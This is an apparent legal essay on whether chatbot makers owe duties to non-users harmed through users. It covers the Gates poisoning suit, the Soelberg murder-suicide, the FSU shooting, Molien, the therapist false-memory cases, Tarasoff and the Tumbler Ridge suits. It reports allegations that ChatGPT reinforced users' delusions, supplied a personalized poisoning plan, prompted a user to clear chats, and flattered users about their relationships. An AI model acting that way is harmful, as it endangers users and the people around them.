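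Gates may not be able to rely on strict liability. The couple lived in North Carolina, where he fell ill, and a statute there rules out strict liability in product cases. The San Francisco court may have to decide which state's law applies. If it chose North Carolina's, Gates would need to prove that OpenAI was careless, and the allegation that the company put engagement before safety would become central.

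### A mother in Connecticut

Suzanne Adams, 83, lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. In August 2025, he killed her and himself. A bank acting as her executor sued OpenAI in San Francisco that December, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). Fortune (2025) lists Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, as another defendant.

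Soelberg's own estate has a separate suit in federal court, which Judge Seeborg refused to halt. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, the mother's estate makes the same claims as her son's, namely strict liability and negligence (for the design and for the failure to warn), wrongful death and unfair competition. It argues that OpenAI owed her a duty because the company released a model that intensified her son's delusions and helped direct them at her. Soelberg allegedly came to believe that his family was spying on him, and Gates says his wife likewise believed that he was spying on her.

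Gates has chats that allegedly discuss a killing at length, but he has to prove that the poisoning happened. The cause of Adams's death, by contrast, is not in doubt, but the chats her son made public do not show him discussing killing her, so OpenAI can argue that it could not have foreseen the killing. The bank can answer that a man who thinks his mother is trying to murder him is dangerous to her even if he never announces a plan.

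The bank's suit is one of the 12 ChatGPT cases coordinated in San Francisco, although the bank opposed coordination, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs who asked for coordination described their cases as involving "consumers injured or killed through use" of ChatGPT. Adams was not hurt by using ChatGPT herself, so a ruling in favour of those consumers might not settle whether OpenAI owed her anything. No court seems to have decided that question by early December 2026, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* shows that families were still pursuing OpenAI there.

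### Strangers in Florida

The Florida State University plaintiffs are further removed from the user because they are not suing as his relatives. The April 2025 shooting killed two people and wounded six. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued in May 2026. In a statement quoted by PBS, she said OpenAI knew this would happen because it had happened before. On this theory, OpenAI had a duty because it knew of a general danger, even if it knew of no threat to a particular person.

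Two other women have filed suits in the federal court in Tallahassee. Madison Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) and Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) both open with a remark by Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier: "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." Fortune (2026) reported that he announced a criminal investigation in April. But his remark implies that ChatGPT is not a person, and a civil court still has to find something that OpenAI did wrong.

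OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could have found in public sources. According to Law360, it asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss one of the suits, arguing among other things that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Joshi filed her response on free speech in October, and the court does not seem to have ruled since.

Gates has an easier argument about foreseeability than these plaintiffs do. The gunman's chats probably contained nothing that pointed to Chabba, whereas Gates's wife was writing about her husband, who lived with her. This difference matters most for a claim that OpenAI should have warned someone. It matters less for a design claim, because a carmaker can be liable for a defective car that injures another driver even if it could not have known who that driver would be.

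### Whether the user's crime lets the company off

A person who carelessly creates a danger can sometimes escape liability because of what someone else did afterwards. Lawyers call the later act a superseding cause, and a deliberate crime is the usual example. The rule has an exception for crimes that a neglected precaution was supposed to prevent. If a landlord leaves the front-door lock broken and an intruder attacks a tenant, the landlord cannot simply blame the intruder, because the lock was meant to keep intruders out.

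This exception should help Gates. Developers train chatbots to refuse to help with poisoning because some users will want to poison somebody. If a chatbot helps anyway, an attempted poisoning is highly foreseeable.

California's supreme court has also held a company liable for what its words led listeners to do. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced after him, and one of them forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The station had to pay the motorist's widow and children, whose claim did not depend on their having listened to the broadcast. However, the teenagers were reckless but did not intend to kill anyone, and the station had set up the race, whereas OpenAI would say that it did not invite anyone to poison a husband.

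OpenAI's argument about public information is weaker here than in the Florida cases because Gates alleges that ChatGPT gave his wife a "personalized plan", which she could not have looked up in a library. OpenAI might also argue that she falsely presented herself to ChatGPT as the likely victim. But a woman who really fears poisoning needs to know how to get medical help and whom to call, not how to hide a killing, so refusing to help with the latter would have harmed almost no genuine victims. This is a strong point for Gates under California's risk-benefit test.

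Gates's account of his wife could still weaken his case. If ChatGPT deluded her into thinking she was in danger, it changed what she wanted, and her crime looks less like an independent decision. But the reminders to clear her conversations suggest she knew she was doing wrong. The more calculating she appears, the more easily OpenAI can argue that she had made up her mind and used ChatGPT as a tool. A jury could believe she was both deluded and calculating, since deluded people also hide things, but Gates's lawyers will have to decide how much to emphasize each.

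Even if the crime does not break the chain of causation, it may reduce what OpenAI pays. Under California law, jurors can divide the fault between the company and the wife, and each is responsible only for its own share of the damages for pain and distress. If jurors assigned the wife 80% of the fault and valued his pain and distress at $1 million, OpenAI would owe $200,000 of that, though it could still have to pay all of his medical bills.

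### If there had been no poison

Gates is seeking damages for physical, emotional and financial harm. His claim for physical harm depends on the poisoning. Parts of his emotional and financial claims presumably do too, such as those for the terror of realising what had happened and for medical costs. It is less clear what he could recover without the poisoning.

Suppose first that his wife had made the plan but never acted on it. That is roughly the case Gates would have if jurors, like the prosecutors, could not find an overt act. He would have no bodily injury, but he would have learned that his wife had planned to kill him with ChatGPT's help. The danger was physical and he was its target, so a court could reasonably say that OpenAI owed him a duty of care. He would still have to show that the law compensates someone for discovering a danger that had passed.

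A husband would lack most of Gates's advantages if there were no poison and no plan, and ChatGPT had simply agreed with his suspicious wife for months until she became convinced that he was spying on her and hiding money, and the marriage ended. Most spouses in press accounts describe this kind of injury. The wife never asked for anything that ChatGPT should obviously have refused. Taking her fears about money seriously is often right, because some husbands do hide assets before a divorce, and a chatbot that dismissed her could do real harm. The defect would have to be subtler, such as ChatGPT's failure to mention that it had heard only one side.

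Alienation of affection would be the natural claim, but North Carolina does not allow it against companies, and California, where Gates sued, abolished it in 1939. Gates has also sued Sam Altman, but he would face the same obstacles there as Karen Pruitt in her hypothetical suit against a chief executive.

Gates could also claim defamation, though this is a less obvious option. If ChatGPT told his wife as a fact that he was spying on her, and he was not, it made a false and damaging statement about him to another person. Robby Starbuck's case against Google shows that a court may let a defamation claim over AI output go forward. However, that case concerned false statements about a public figure, whereas ChatGPT's only information about Gates was what his wife had typed. A reply such as "it sounds as if he is hiding something" is an opinion about her account, and courts rarely treat such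 opinions as defamatory.

A suit by an anonymous Californian woman is closer to a non-user's claim without bodily injury. Her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, came to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea, and she alleges that GPT-4o reinforced this delusion. Bloomberg Government reported that he allegedly used the model to write false clinical-style reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous, then sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. She is suing for negligence, strict product liability and negligent entrustment, a claim people usually bring against someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk.

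Negligent entrustment depends on what the company knew about the user, which the two sides dispute. OpenAI says it suspended the user's account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. The plaintiff's lawyer says it had refused to act for months. Judge Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The interim order did not decide whether OpenAI owed her a duty, but it shows that a non-user who is in danger can obtain someone else's conversations early in a case. A husband whose wife has merely stopped trusting him could not claim the same urgency. He would also struggle to show that OpenAI knew anything was wrong, and usually only his wife would have seen what the chatbot said.

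A negligence claim over the marriage alone would also be difficult because so many people could bring one. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), California's supreme court held that employers owed a duty to members of a worker's household who breathed asbestos from his clothes. But in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), it refused to recognise a duty to a worker's wife who caught Covid from him, although her infection was foreseeable. The court feared a flood of claims over infections that would be hard to trace to any one employer. A marriage that fails while one spouse is using a chatbot looks more like the Covid case than the asbestos case, because failed marriages are common and have many possible causes.

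Both of those cases at least involved a physical illness. Without the poison, Gates would be seeking damages only for distress and a lost marriage. In *Molien v. Kaiser* (1980), California's supreme court let a husband sue over roughly that combination, but the defendant was a hospital that had misdiagnosed his wife.

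## Molien v. Kaiser: a broken marriage without bodily injury

Stephen Molien's marriage broke up over a false diagnosis that his wife had received from a doctor she trusted. Valerie Molien went for a routine check-up at Kaiser, the couple's health plan, where a staff doctor, Thomas Kilbridge, wrongly told her she had infectious syphilis. She took massive doses of penicillin she did not need. Kilbridge also instructed her to tell her husband, whose blood tests showed he did not have the disease. But syphilis normally spreads through sex, so she suspected him of sleeping with someone else. They quarrelled, and divorce proceedings followed.

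In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), five of the seven judges on the Supreme Court of California let a husband sue for his own distress and for lost consortium. The case resembles James Gates's without the poison, with a doctor in place of ChatGPT and a disease in place of hidden money. A lower court had dismissed the case before trial, so the facts are only the husband's allegations.

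### Two claims from one wrong diagnosis

Kaiser's first objection to the distress claim was that Molien had not been in the room when Kilbridge gave the diagnosis. Since 1968, California had let a mother sue for the shock of watching a driver kill her child, but hearing bad news later from a relative was a weaker case. Justice Mosk answered that Molien was a "direct victim" of the mistake, not a bystander to his wife's injury. A doctor could easily predict what such a diagnosis would do to a married couple, and Kilbridge had told Molien's wife to have her husband examined. Kaiser therefore owed Molien, as well as his wife, a duty to diagnose her carefully.

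The other objection was that Molien had no physical injury, which California courts had generally required in negligence cases as a safeguard against faked distress. Mosk thought this was a poor safeguard because it allowed claims from people with a trivial bruise, barred them from people with severe and genuine distress, and encouraged plaintiffs to exaggerate their headaches and nausea. He instead required that the distress be serious and that something about the circumstances make it believable, a test that a false diagnosis of syphilis easily met.

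The consortium claim depended instead on what Kilbridge had done to Valerie. California had recognised such claims only since 1974, in the case of a woman whose husband was paralysed when a pipe weighing over 600 pounds hit him on the head. Kaiser wanted to limit such claims to cases of severe physical injury. Mosk refused, reasoning that psychosis or chronic depression can damage a marriage just as badly. But the other spouse's injury must be serious enough to suggest more than superficial or temporary harm to the marriage.

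Justice Clark, dissenting, accused the majority of "sanctioning claims for hurt feelings". He cited a 1944 study of 301 cases in which people blamed an injury on a mental shock. The study found adequate proof of the cause in only 55 of them, and Clark knew of no evidence that psychiatrists or jurors had improved since. His concern applies strongly to chatbots, because a chat history can prove what a chatbot told a suspicious wife but not that she would otherwise have trusted her husband.

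### Why foreseeable distress is no longer enough

Twelve years after *Molien*, the same court ruled that the decision does not require companies to avoid causing all foreseeable distress. Such a duty would help almost every spouse in the press accounts of chatbots and divorce.

In *Burgess v. Superior Court (Gupta)* (1992), the Supreme Court of California let a mother sue her obstetrician for her own distress after her baby went without enough oxygen for about 44 minutes before delivery and suffered permanent brain damage. The court allowed this because she was the obstetrician's patient too, but it warned against relying on *Molien* for the idea that foreseeability alone creates a duty. To sue as a direct victim, a person must show a duty that the defendant took on, that the law imposes, or that comes from their existing relationship. Everyone else must sue as a bystander. A bystander has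 to be closely related to the injured person, be present and aware of the injury as it happens, and suffer more distress than a disinterested witness would.

A year later, the Supreme Court of California's *Huggins v. Longs Drug Stores California, Inc* (1993) showed how strict this rule was. A pharmacy had labelled a two-month-old's medicine with five times the dose his doctor ordered. His parents followed the label and were horrified to learn that they had injured him. The court held that they could not recover as direct victims, because the baby was the pharmacy's only patient. The majority distinguished *Molien* because the doctor in that case had directed his patient to inform her husband. Mosk, who had written *Molien*, dissented.

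Plaintiffs who have an existing relationship with the defendant can still lose. In *Bro v. Glaser* (1994), parents lost a claim against their doctor for negligently caused distress.

Under these rulings, Gates would probably lose a claim for distress over his marriage alone. OpenAI had no relationship with him that concerned his marriage, and it took on no task for his benefit. His claim might be slightly stronger if ChatGPT had told his wife to confront him with its conclusions. But Kilbridge wanted Molien to know so that he could get tested and, if necessary, treated, whereas telling Gates's wife to accuse him would not have been for his benefit.

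### Smith v. Pust and old claims under new names

Another obstacle is *§ 43.5* of the California Civil Code (1939), which abolished heart-balm claims. It provides that "no cause of action arises" for alienation of affection, criminal conversation, seduction of an adult or breach of promise to marry. It does not mention negligence, so plaintiffs have tried presenting their claims as negligence instead.

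One of them was Cain Smith, whose wife MaryBeth saw a therapist, Keith Pust, every week from October 1989 to May 1990 about childhood sexual abuse. Near the end, Pust had sex with her in a car. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Smith v. Pust* (1993), Smith sued for malpractice because he had attended two of her sessions and considered himself a patient too. The court treated the suit as in substance one for criminal conversation and alienation of affection, because Pust had slept with Smith's wife and this had helped to end the marriage.

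A plaintiff can avoid this result by showing that the defendant broke an independent duty. After comparing five earlier cases, the court required a genuine professional relationship between the plaintiff and the defendant, and a meaningful connection between the wrongful conduct and the purpose of that relationship. Smith met neither requirement. The therapy was for his wife's own problems, and the court noted that he had left one session 15 minutes early. The husband in *Richard H. v. Larry D.* (1988) could sue because he and his wife had both gone to a psychiatrist, partly for marriage counselling, and the psychiatrist secretly slept with her.

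Smith also claimed that Pust had intentionally inflicted distress on him. That claim requires conduct that is aimed at the plaintiff or happens in his presence. The court observed that "people usually have sex for other reasons than to annoy third parties," and found that the sex was neither aimed at Smith nor done in his presence.

The statute does not bar every claim that arises from a romance. As *Richard H. v. Larry D.* explains, a doctor who passes off sex as treatment is still liable, and so is a person who injures a lover by lying about having a disease. In both examples, the injured person is the one deceived. By analogy, if a companion app persuaded a married man that he was writing to a real woman, the deceit claim would belong to him, not his wife.

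Some states are stricter than California. In cases that *Smith v. Pust* cites, courts in Maryland and Michigan rejected suits by husbands whose marriage counsellors had slept with their wives, even though the husbands had also been clients. Alabama's supreme court overturned a large jury verdict for a plaintiff named Faulkner. The website DivorceInfo quotes that court as refusing any claim over interference with a marriage, "no matter how denominated".

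One way to tell a disguised claim from a real one is to ask whether the defendant would still have wronged the plaintiff if the marriage had survived. Kaiser would have, since its mistake sent Molien for blood tests and gave him a serious fright. Smith complained only about what Pust had done to his marriage. Most spouses who blame a chatbot are in Smith's position. A couples app might be an exception, because both partners use it and its purpose is to help them. The one that Jiang and colleagues tested might therefore expose its maker to more claims than a companion chatbot that never deals with the wife. That would be perverse, though a court might decide that using an app is not a professional relationship.

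### A divorce is not an injury in product law

A spouse suing under product liability would not have to prove intent, but that law generally covers injury to a person or damage to property other than the product itself. If a faulty heater burns down a house, the owners can recover for the house. But when a couple divorces after arguing about a heater, their legal fees and second rent are pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or property damage, which courts usually leave to contract law.

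A widely used American guide to product law also covers people whom the product did not injure. They can recover if they suffer a loss because the product hurt somebody else and that injury interferes with an interest the law protects. In one of the guide's examples, a manufacturer swaps the labels for oxygen and nitrous oxide on a dentist's machine. A patient dies, the publicity ruins the dentist's practice, and she can recover her lost income although she was not hurt herself.

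Loss of consortium follows this rule too. A wife can recover for the loss of her husband's company if a defective product injures him. But if the product only changes his feelings about her, he has no injury to support her claim, and in states that have abolished alienation of affection, the law no longer protects her interest in keeping those feelings.

Under the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *CACI No. 3920. Loss of Consortium (Noneconomic Damage)* (2023), jurors consider the wife's loss only if they decide that the injured husband "has proved" his own claim.

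To see how these rules combine, suppose Karen and Dale Pruitt, the invented couple from Utah, live in Fresno, California. Dale again downloads a companion app and names his devoted chatbot girlfriend Tess.

### If Dale has a breakdown

In this version, Dale has no history of mental illness. After four months with Tess, he is sleeping three hours a night and believes the company is holding her prisoner. He drives to its offices to free her, and the police take him to hospital. Doctors diagnose a psychotic episode and keep him for 16 days. He cannot work for five months, and at home he barely speaks.

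Dale has the main claim. He could sue for negligence and, if the court accepts that the app is a product, for a design defect and a failure to warn. He would seek his hospital bills, lost pay, and damages for his suffering. The company might object that product law does not cover psychosis. Mosk's reasons for treating mental illness as seriously as a broken bone would help Dale, but *Molien* was a negligence case, so they do not settle the question for strict liability. Dale could at least claim some physical harm from months without proper sleep.

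Karen can claim loss of consortium. She does not need a divorce, because a partial loss is enough, according to a July 2026 draft of the California Courts' jury instructions. The draft also lists several limits on what she could recover.

- She gets nothing for any period in which she would have lost Dale's companionship anyway. If the marriage was already going to end within a year, the company would owe her for a year at most.
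- Dale's own carelessness can reduce her award, much as the wife's share of the fault could reduce what OpenAI owes Gates.
- She has no claim if he has none. A valid waiver in the app's terms of use could therefore defeat her case too, even though she never agreed to it.

The draft also confirms that California gives no consortium claim to children, parents or unmarried partners. If the Pruitts had a daughter who spent those months with a silent father, she could not recover damages for it.

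Karen would find it much harder to recover for her own distress. She had no relationship with the company, so she would have to sue as a bystander. The bystander test suits events like a car crash, which happens at a definite time and place. Dale became ill gradually, behind a closed door, while she thought he was working late. She may have been present for the worst of it, but she did not know the app was making him ill.

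Karen's claim is harder to decide if Dale recovers and then leaves her. The company would say that her claim for losses after his recovery is really a claim for alienation of affection, and *Smith v. Pust* would support that argument. Karen would answer that the illness ended the marriage. Molien's claim survived although his marriage had broken up, so a divorce does not rule out consortium damages. But if Dale says he left because he had been unhappy for years, a court could reasonably limit her damages to the months of illness.

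### If Dale is well and leaves

Now suppose Dale never becomes ill. He sleeps normally, goes to work, cancels the marriage counsellor on Tess's advice and moves out after fourteen months, as he did in Utah.

Dale has no injury to sue over, and he may be satisfied with the product, so Karen has no consortium claim. She can't sue for alienation of affection in California, and a judge would probably see a negligence suit as the same claim relabelled. A claim for intentionally inflicted distress would probably fail as Smith's did, because the app sent its messages to Dale rather than to Karen.

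So neither spouse is likely to recover anything, although Karen has lost more of her husband's companionship than she did when he was in hospital. This result is hard to defend if the law is meant to compensate people for losing a companion. It makes more sense if the law is also meant to respect a healthy adult's decision to leave, which is largely why states abolished the old claim.

Karen's lawyer would have an incentive to look for a diagnosis. If a psychiatrist testified that Dale had become compulsively dependent on the app, this version would begin to resemble the one with the breakdown. Mosk complained that requiring a physical injury led plaintiffs to exaggerate their headaches. Requiring a mental illness could similarly lead a wife to exaggerate her husband's symptoms. In some cases she would be right that he was ill, and he would be too ill to see it. But Dale would probably be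 the company's best witness, because he could testify that he was never ill and preferred to live alone with his phone. It would be uncomfortable to watch a court decide that he was wrong about his own mind so that his wife could be paid.

### If Dale spends the savings

In the last version, Dale is well and still lives at home, but he has spent $41,000 of the couple's savings on the app, mostly on extra voice calls and virtual presents for Tess.

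Product liability is of little use here. Dale spent the money on things he wanted at the time, so the app did not damage it as a fire damages a house.

Dale may still have a claim under consumer law if the company misled him, for instance by hiding the price of the calls or having Tess insist that she was a real woman who needed rent money. Megan Garcia's similar claims survived a motion to dismiss in Florida. Without deception, this claim would fail, even if Dale regrets the money he spent.

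Karen is in a better position than in the version where he leaves. California generally treats money that either spouse earns during the marriage as belonging to both, so some of the $41,000 was hers. She could try to join a claim against the company for deception, but she would have to explain how it deceived her when she didn't know about the app. Her more natural claim is against Dale, because spouses in California owe each other duties in managing shared money. A divorce court can take his spending into account, though that may not help her much if there is nothing left to divide.

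Neither of them could expect much in damages for distress. In *Erlich v. Menezes*, a jury awarded a couple the full cost of repairing a house that their contractor had built negligently, plus damages for their distress. The Supreme Court of California rejected the distress damages because the contractor's negligence had directly caused only financial loss and property damage, and he had broken no duty apart from the contract. Karen's distress came from reading a bank statement, so she is unlikely to recover for it either.

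The answer could change if Dale had spent the money during the breakdown. He could then argue that the app made him ill and that he emptied the account because he was ill, so the $41,000 would be a financial consequence of a personal injury, like his lost pay. He probably couldn't recover money he spent in the first month, when he was sleeping well and joking with colleagues about his virtual girlfriend.

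## Ramona v. Isabella and Mower v. Baird: therapists and their patients' families

Spouses who blame a chatbot for their divorce often complain that it was told only one side of the story and confirmed it. Patients' relatives have made the same complaint about therapists, and a few have won. They alleged that the therapist persuaded a patient of something false about a family member, whereas the therapist in *Smith v. Pust* slept with his patient.

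Holly Ramona sued her father Gary in California in 1990, alleging that he had molested her throughout her childhood. She said the memories had begun to surface only that year. In 1991 Gary Ramona sued the therapists who had treated her, in *Ramona v. Isabella*. On 13 May 1994 a jury in Napa found that two therapists had given his adult daughter false memories, and awarded him $500,000 of the $8 million he had sought. The foreman said the jurors wanted to send a message to a medical profession that people had long thought of as "untouchable", according to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1994).

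Ramona's daughter, the patient, rejected the verdict. She believed the therapists had helped her, and told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the jury had given her father "ammunition" against her. Similarly, Dale Pruitt would probably testify for the maker of his companion app.

A note on Johnston's *Spectral Evidence* (1997), a book about the *Ramona* trial, says the case brought the dispute over recovered memories to national attention. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Fictitious Memories* said it was the first time a non-patient could sue a therapist over the incidental effects of treating someone else. But a jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and in 1999 a California appeals court held in *Trear v. Sills* that therapists owe no duty to an adult patient's parent over allegedly false memories of abuse. A husband suing a chatbot company in California could cite *Ramona* as a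 sign of what jurors might think, but the company would cite *Trear*, and a judge would probably agree with the company.

### Illinois: a duty to the patient alone

In *Doe v. McKay* (1998), the Illinois Supreme Court considered similar allegations from a father. His daughter, born in 1964, began seeing the psychologist Bobbie McKay in 1990. At a joint session in February 1992, the daughter accused him of abusing her when she was about 11. McKay allegedly told him that he had repressed his memories of it, which meant his denial proved nothing. He said he later learned that McKay had arranged the session to shock him into confessing. He had paid $3,208 for McKay's treatment of his daughter and $4,435 for his own sessions with one of McKay's colleagues.

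The court held that a therapist's duty of care runs only to the patient. A therapist who also had to answer to the patient's relatives might choose a treatment that was safer for herself but worse for the patient. She might also be unable to defend herself. The daughter, who was McKay's patient, had refused to waive confidentiality, so McKay could neither confirm nor deny what she had said in their sessions. The court also saw no obvious limit to this liability, since anyone who gives advice could become liable for what people do with it. And a jury would have to set damages for an estrangement that might end in a reconciliation the following year.

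The judges added that the daughter could sue McKay for malpractice herself if she thought McKay had wronged her. This does little to help an innocent father, because a daughter who believes a false memory has no reason to sue the person who helped her find it.

Illinois applies this rule even to bodily injuries. In an earlier case, a recently discharged psychiatric patient took prescribed drugs, drank alcohol and drove into a tree. His injured passenger could not sue the doctors for failing to warn the patient about the drugs. If an Illinois court treated a chatbot company like a doctor, James Gates might lose even if he proved the poisoning. But the father in *Doe v. McKay* also claimed that McKay had treated him as a patient, and those claims were still pending when the supreme court ruled.

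### Utah: a duty not to be reckless

The Utah Supreme Court took a position closer to the father's in *Mower v. Baird* (2018). In March 2011 Lidia Mower began taking her four-year-old daughter to a therapist, Nancy Baird, without telling her husband Thomas. By the end of the first assessment, Baird had allegedly assumed that Thomas had abused the girl, partly because of what Lidia had told her. The state's child welfare agency said the information did not justify a report, but asked Baird to gather more.

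Under established guidelines, Baird should have stopped the therapy and let a trained forensic interviewer take over. Instead she allegedly continued until October 2012, repeatedly asking the girl about the same events, and made no electronic recording of the early sessions. Thomas learned of the therapy from papers in his divorce. The agency recorded the abuse as "supported", then changed its finding to "unsupported" after he challenged it, and a juvenile court found the abuse allegations unsubstantiated. A trial judge dismissed his suit against Baird and her employer. The supreme court revived it before anyone had tested his allegations against them.

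The court based its decision on the difference between acting and failing to act. In Utah, people whose actions create a risk of physical harm ordinarily owe a duty of care to those they endanger, even strangers. The court had already applied this rule to medicine. University of Utah College of Law's *Utah Enacts the Nonpatient Cause of Action* describes a nurse practitioner who had prescribed a man at least six medications. He killed his wife, and the court let the couple's children pursue a negligence claim over the prescriptions. A therapist who questions a small girl until she accuses her father is also acting. The physical risk is less obvious, but the court observed that people sometimes attack a suspected child abuser, and cited the example of a woman who shot her husband while they argued about such an accusation.

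Thomas Mower's injury was mainly emotional, so he had to meet a further test. The court allows damages for severe emotional distress only if the activity necessarily involves the plaintiff's emotional well-being and carelessness is especially likely to cause such distress. It expected very few activities to qualify. Treating a child for suspected abuse by a parent does, because a falsely accused parent may lose both his child and his reputation.

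Even then, the court drew the duty narrowly.

- It protects the parents of a patient who is still a child. Holly Ramona's father would fall outside it.
- It covers false memories or accusations of sexual abuse by that parent, and no other kind of family quarrel.
- The therapist must have been reckless. Ordinary carelessness is not enough.
- The parent must prove that the accusation is false, and that his distress produced severe mental or physical symptoms.

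The court borrowed part of this from Wisconsin, whose supreme court had allowed claims by wrongly accused parents but not by the unknown number of other people whose relationship with a patient suffers because of therapy. Most spouses who blame a chatbot belong to the second group. New Hampshire and Michigan also recognise some duty to accused parents, while courts in Connecticut, Maine and Pennsylvania have refused to. A Wisconsin jury later awarded one couple $1 million over their daughter's false memories. Courthouse News' *Parents Win $1M Award in False Memory Case* called the award a blow to the rights of mental health patients.

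### Divided loyalty and real victims

Suppose a nine-year-old girl tells her therapist that she hates going to her father's house, and the therapist wonders whether he is abusing her. If the father can sue the therapist for being wrong, she has a reason not to ask, or to refer the girl to someone else. If he is abusing the girl, the threat of a lawsuit has helped him. Several organisations for victims of abuse supported McKay in Illinois for reasons like these, while the False Memory Syndrome Foundation supported the father.

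The Utah court answered that a therapist already owes her patient competent treatment, and a father's claim requires nothing more of her. Her loyalties to the patient and the father conflict less than they seem to, because a child gains nothing from falsely believing that her father raped her. If the accusation is true, the father loses his case. The recklessness standard protects a therapist who makes an honest mistake in a difficult field, and a judge can order the parties to keep treatment records confidential.

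These are good answers to the question of who should win, but they do less to stop guilty parents from suing. A guilty father can file a complaint, demand his daughter's records and frighten her therapist for a year before anyone decides whether he is lying. The recklessness standard makes such suits harder to bring and probably makes therapists less nervous, but it can't prevent them all. Utah's compromise still seems better than Illinois's complete bar, at least where a therapist has ignored her profession's methods and a child has lost a parent as a result.

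### Tarasoff and the duty to protect someone in danger

The most famous case about therapists and people who aren't their patients concerns a different duty. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at the University of California, told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and released him after he promised to avoid her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her.

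In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person once they know, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens her. Reasonable care could include warning her or calling the police. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that now require therapists to act in such cases and 17 more that permit it.

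Tarasoff's parents complained that Poddar's therapist had done too little about a danger he had learned of but not created, whereas Thomas Mower complained that Baird had caused the harm through her own treatment. The law usually demands much less of people who fail to help than of people who cause harm. A driver must take care not to hit a pedestrian, but a passer-by who finds the pedestrian lying in the road generally has no duty to help. The court in *Tarasoff* made an exception because of the relationship between therapist and patient.

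Gates could use both arguments, but Karen Pruitt could use only the one about causing harm. No one was about to attack her, and if the company had told her that Dale was falling out of love, it would have violated his privacy and done little to help the marriage.

### How far a chatbot resembles a therapist

Baird allegedly accepted a mother's account of an absent father and then confirmed it through her questions. A chatbot does something similar when it tells a woman that her husband is spying on her. If courts accept that the company is responsible for what its software writes, the reply is also an action by the company, so the company could not say that it had merely failed to help.

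Chatbots are less like the therapists in these cases when it comes to the source of the false belief. The psychologist Behnke describes the therapists' fault as helping to "create, nurture, or publicize" false memories, whereas people mostly bring their own suspicions to a chatbot, which then nurtures them. McKay's patient had allegedly been unaware of any abuse before her treatment, and an expert might similarly be able to show from the chat history that a chatbot had introduced an accusation.

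It is also hard to prove the belief false. Phone records and bank statements might show that Gates was not spying on his wife or hiding money, but no evidence could show that ChatGPT was wrong to call a wife's request not to fight in front of the children "avoidance through boundaries", as it did in the car recording that Dupré describes. Utah's answer to the problem of divided loyalty depends on this proof, because it separates the wrongly accused parent from the guilty one. A husband whose wife left after a chatbot called him selfish cannot offer it, and she may even have been right to leave.

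A therapist treating a child for suspected abuse has a particular parent in mind and knows how a mistake would harm him. A general chatbot may have no diagnosis or treatment plan. A man may ask it for a recipe on Monday and complain about his wife on Tuesday, without either conversation being part of a course of treatment.

Chatbot companies would also argue that they are not therapists. General chatbots operate without oversight from licensed professionals, according to Route Fifty's *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026). It would be strange if a company owed people less because it did part of a therapist's job without a licence. But the missing licence does undermine one of the Utah court's replies, because Baird's profession already had guidance on questioning children, and no profession has written any for chatbots discussing marriages. A judge would have to decide what counts as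 careful treatment of a one-sided complaint. A company might be reckless by any standard if it measured how often its model flattered people about their relationships, then released it without trying to reduce the flattery.

An app would be easier to hold to a therapist's standard if its maker sold it as a therapist. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) describes a bill that would forbid such marketing and require a licensed professional to assess a chatbot's decisions about therapy.

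Chatbot cases are in some respects simpler than cases against human therapists. Baird's early sessions were not recorded, but a chatbot company may have a complete record of a user's conversations. The company is also freer to defend itself than McKay was, because it doesn't need its users to waive a therapist's privilege. As with therapy patients, the user would be the one to lose privacy, since her chats could come before a court even if she had never wanted her husband to sue.

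The risk of silencing real victims is greater with chatbots because each one serves far more people than a therapist does. A therapist who fears a lawsuit may fail the few dozen people she treats, but a company that fears one could make its chatbot evasive with every abused wife who uses it. Utah's narrow rule would therefore suit chatbots better than a broad one. It could cover a false and serious accusation of fact that the chatbot itself recklessly supplied, while leaving ordinary advice about marriages alone.

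### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Proposals for AI companies have focused on *Tarasoff*. Most respond to a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, when 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she described scenes of gun violence. Its employees debated whether to tell the police, but the company decided that the messages did not meet its threshold of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. She opened a second account. Newsday reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

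Seven families sued OpenAI in San Francisco in April. Thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. On 21 September the province and the local school board filed their own suit, seeking the cost of the emergency response, medical care and a new school. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that their complaint starts from *Tarasoff*, and that no court has applied that duty to an AI company. They allege that OpenAI's reviewers saw a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but that its leaders declined. They also claim that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect threats and refer them, then did so carelessly. That theory could succeed against any company that does less for safety than it promises.

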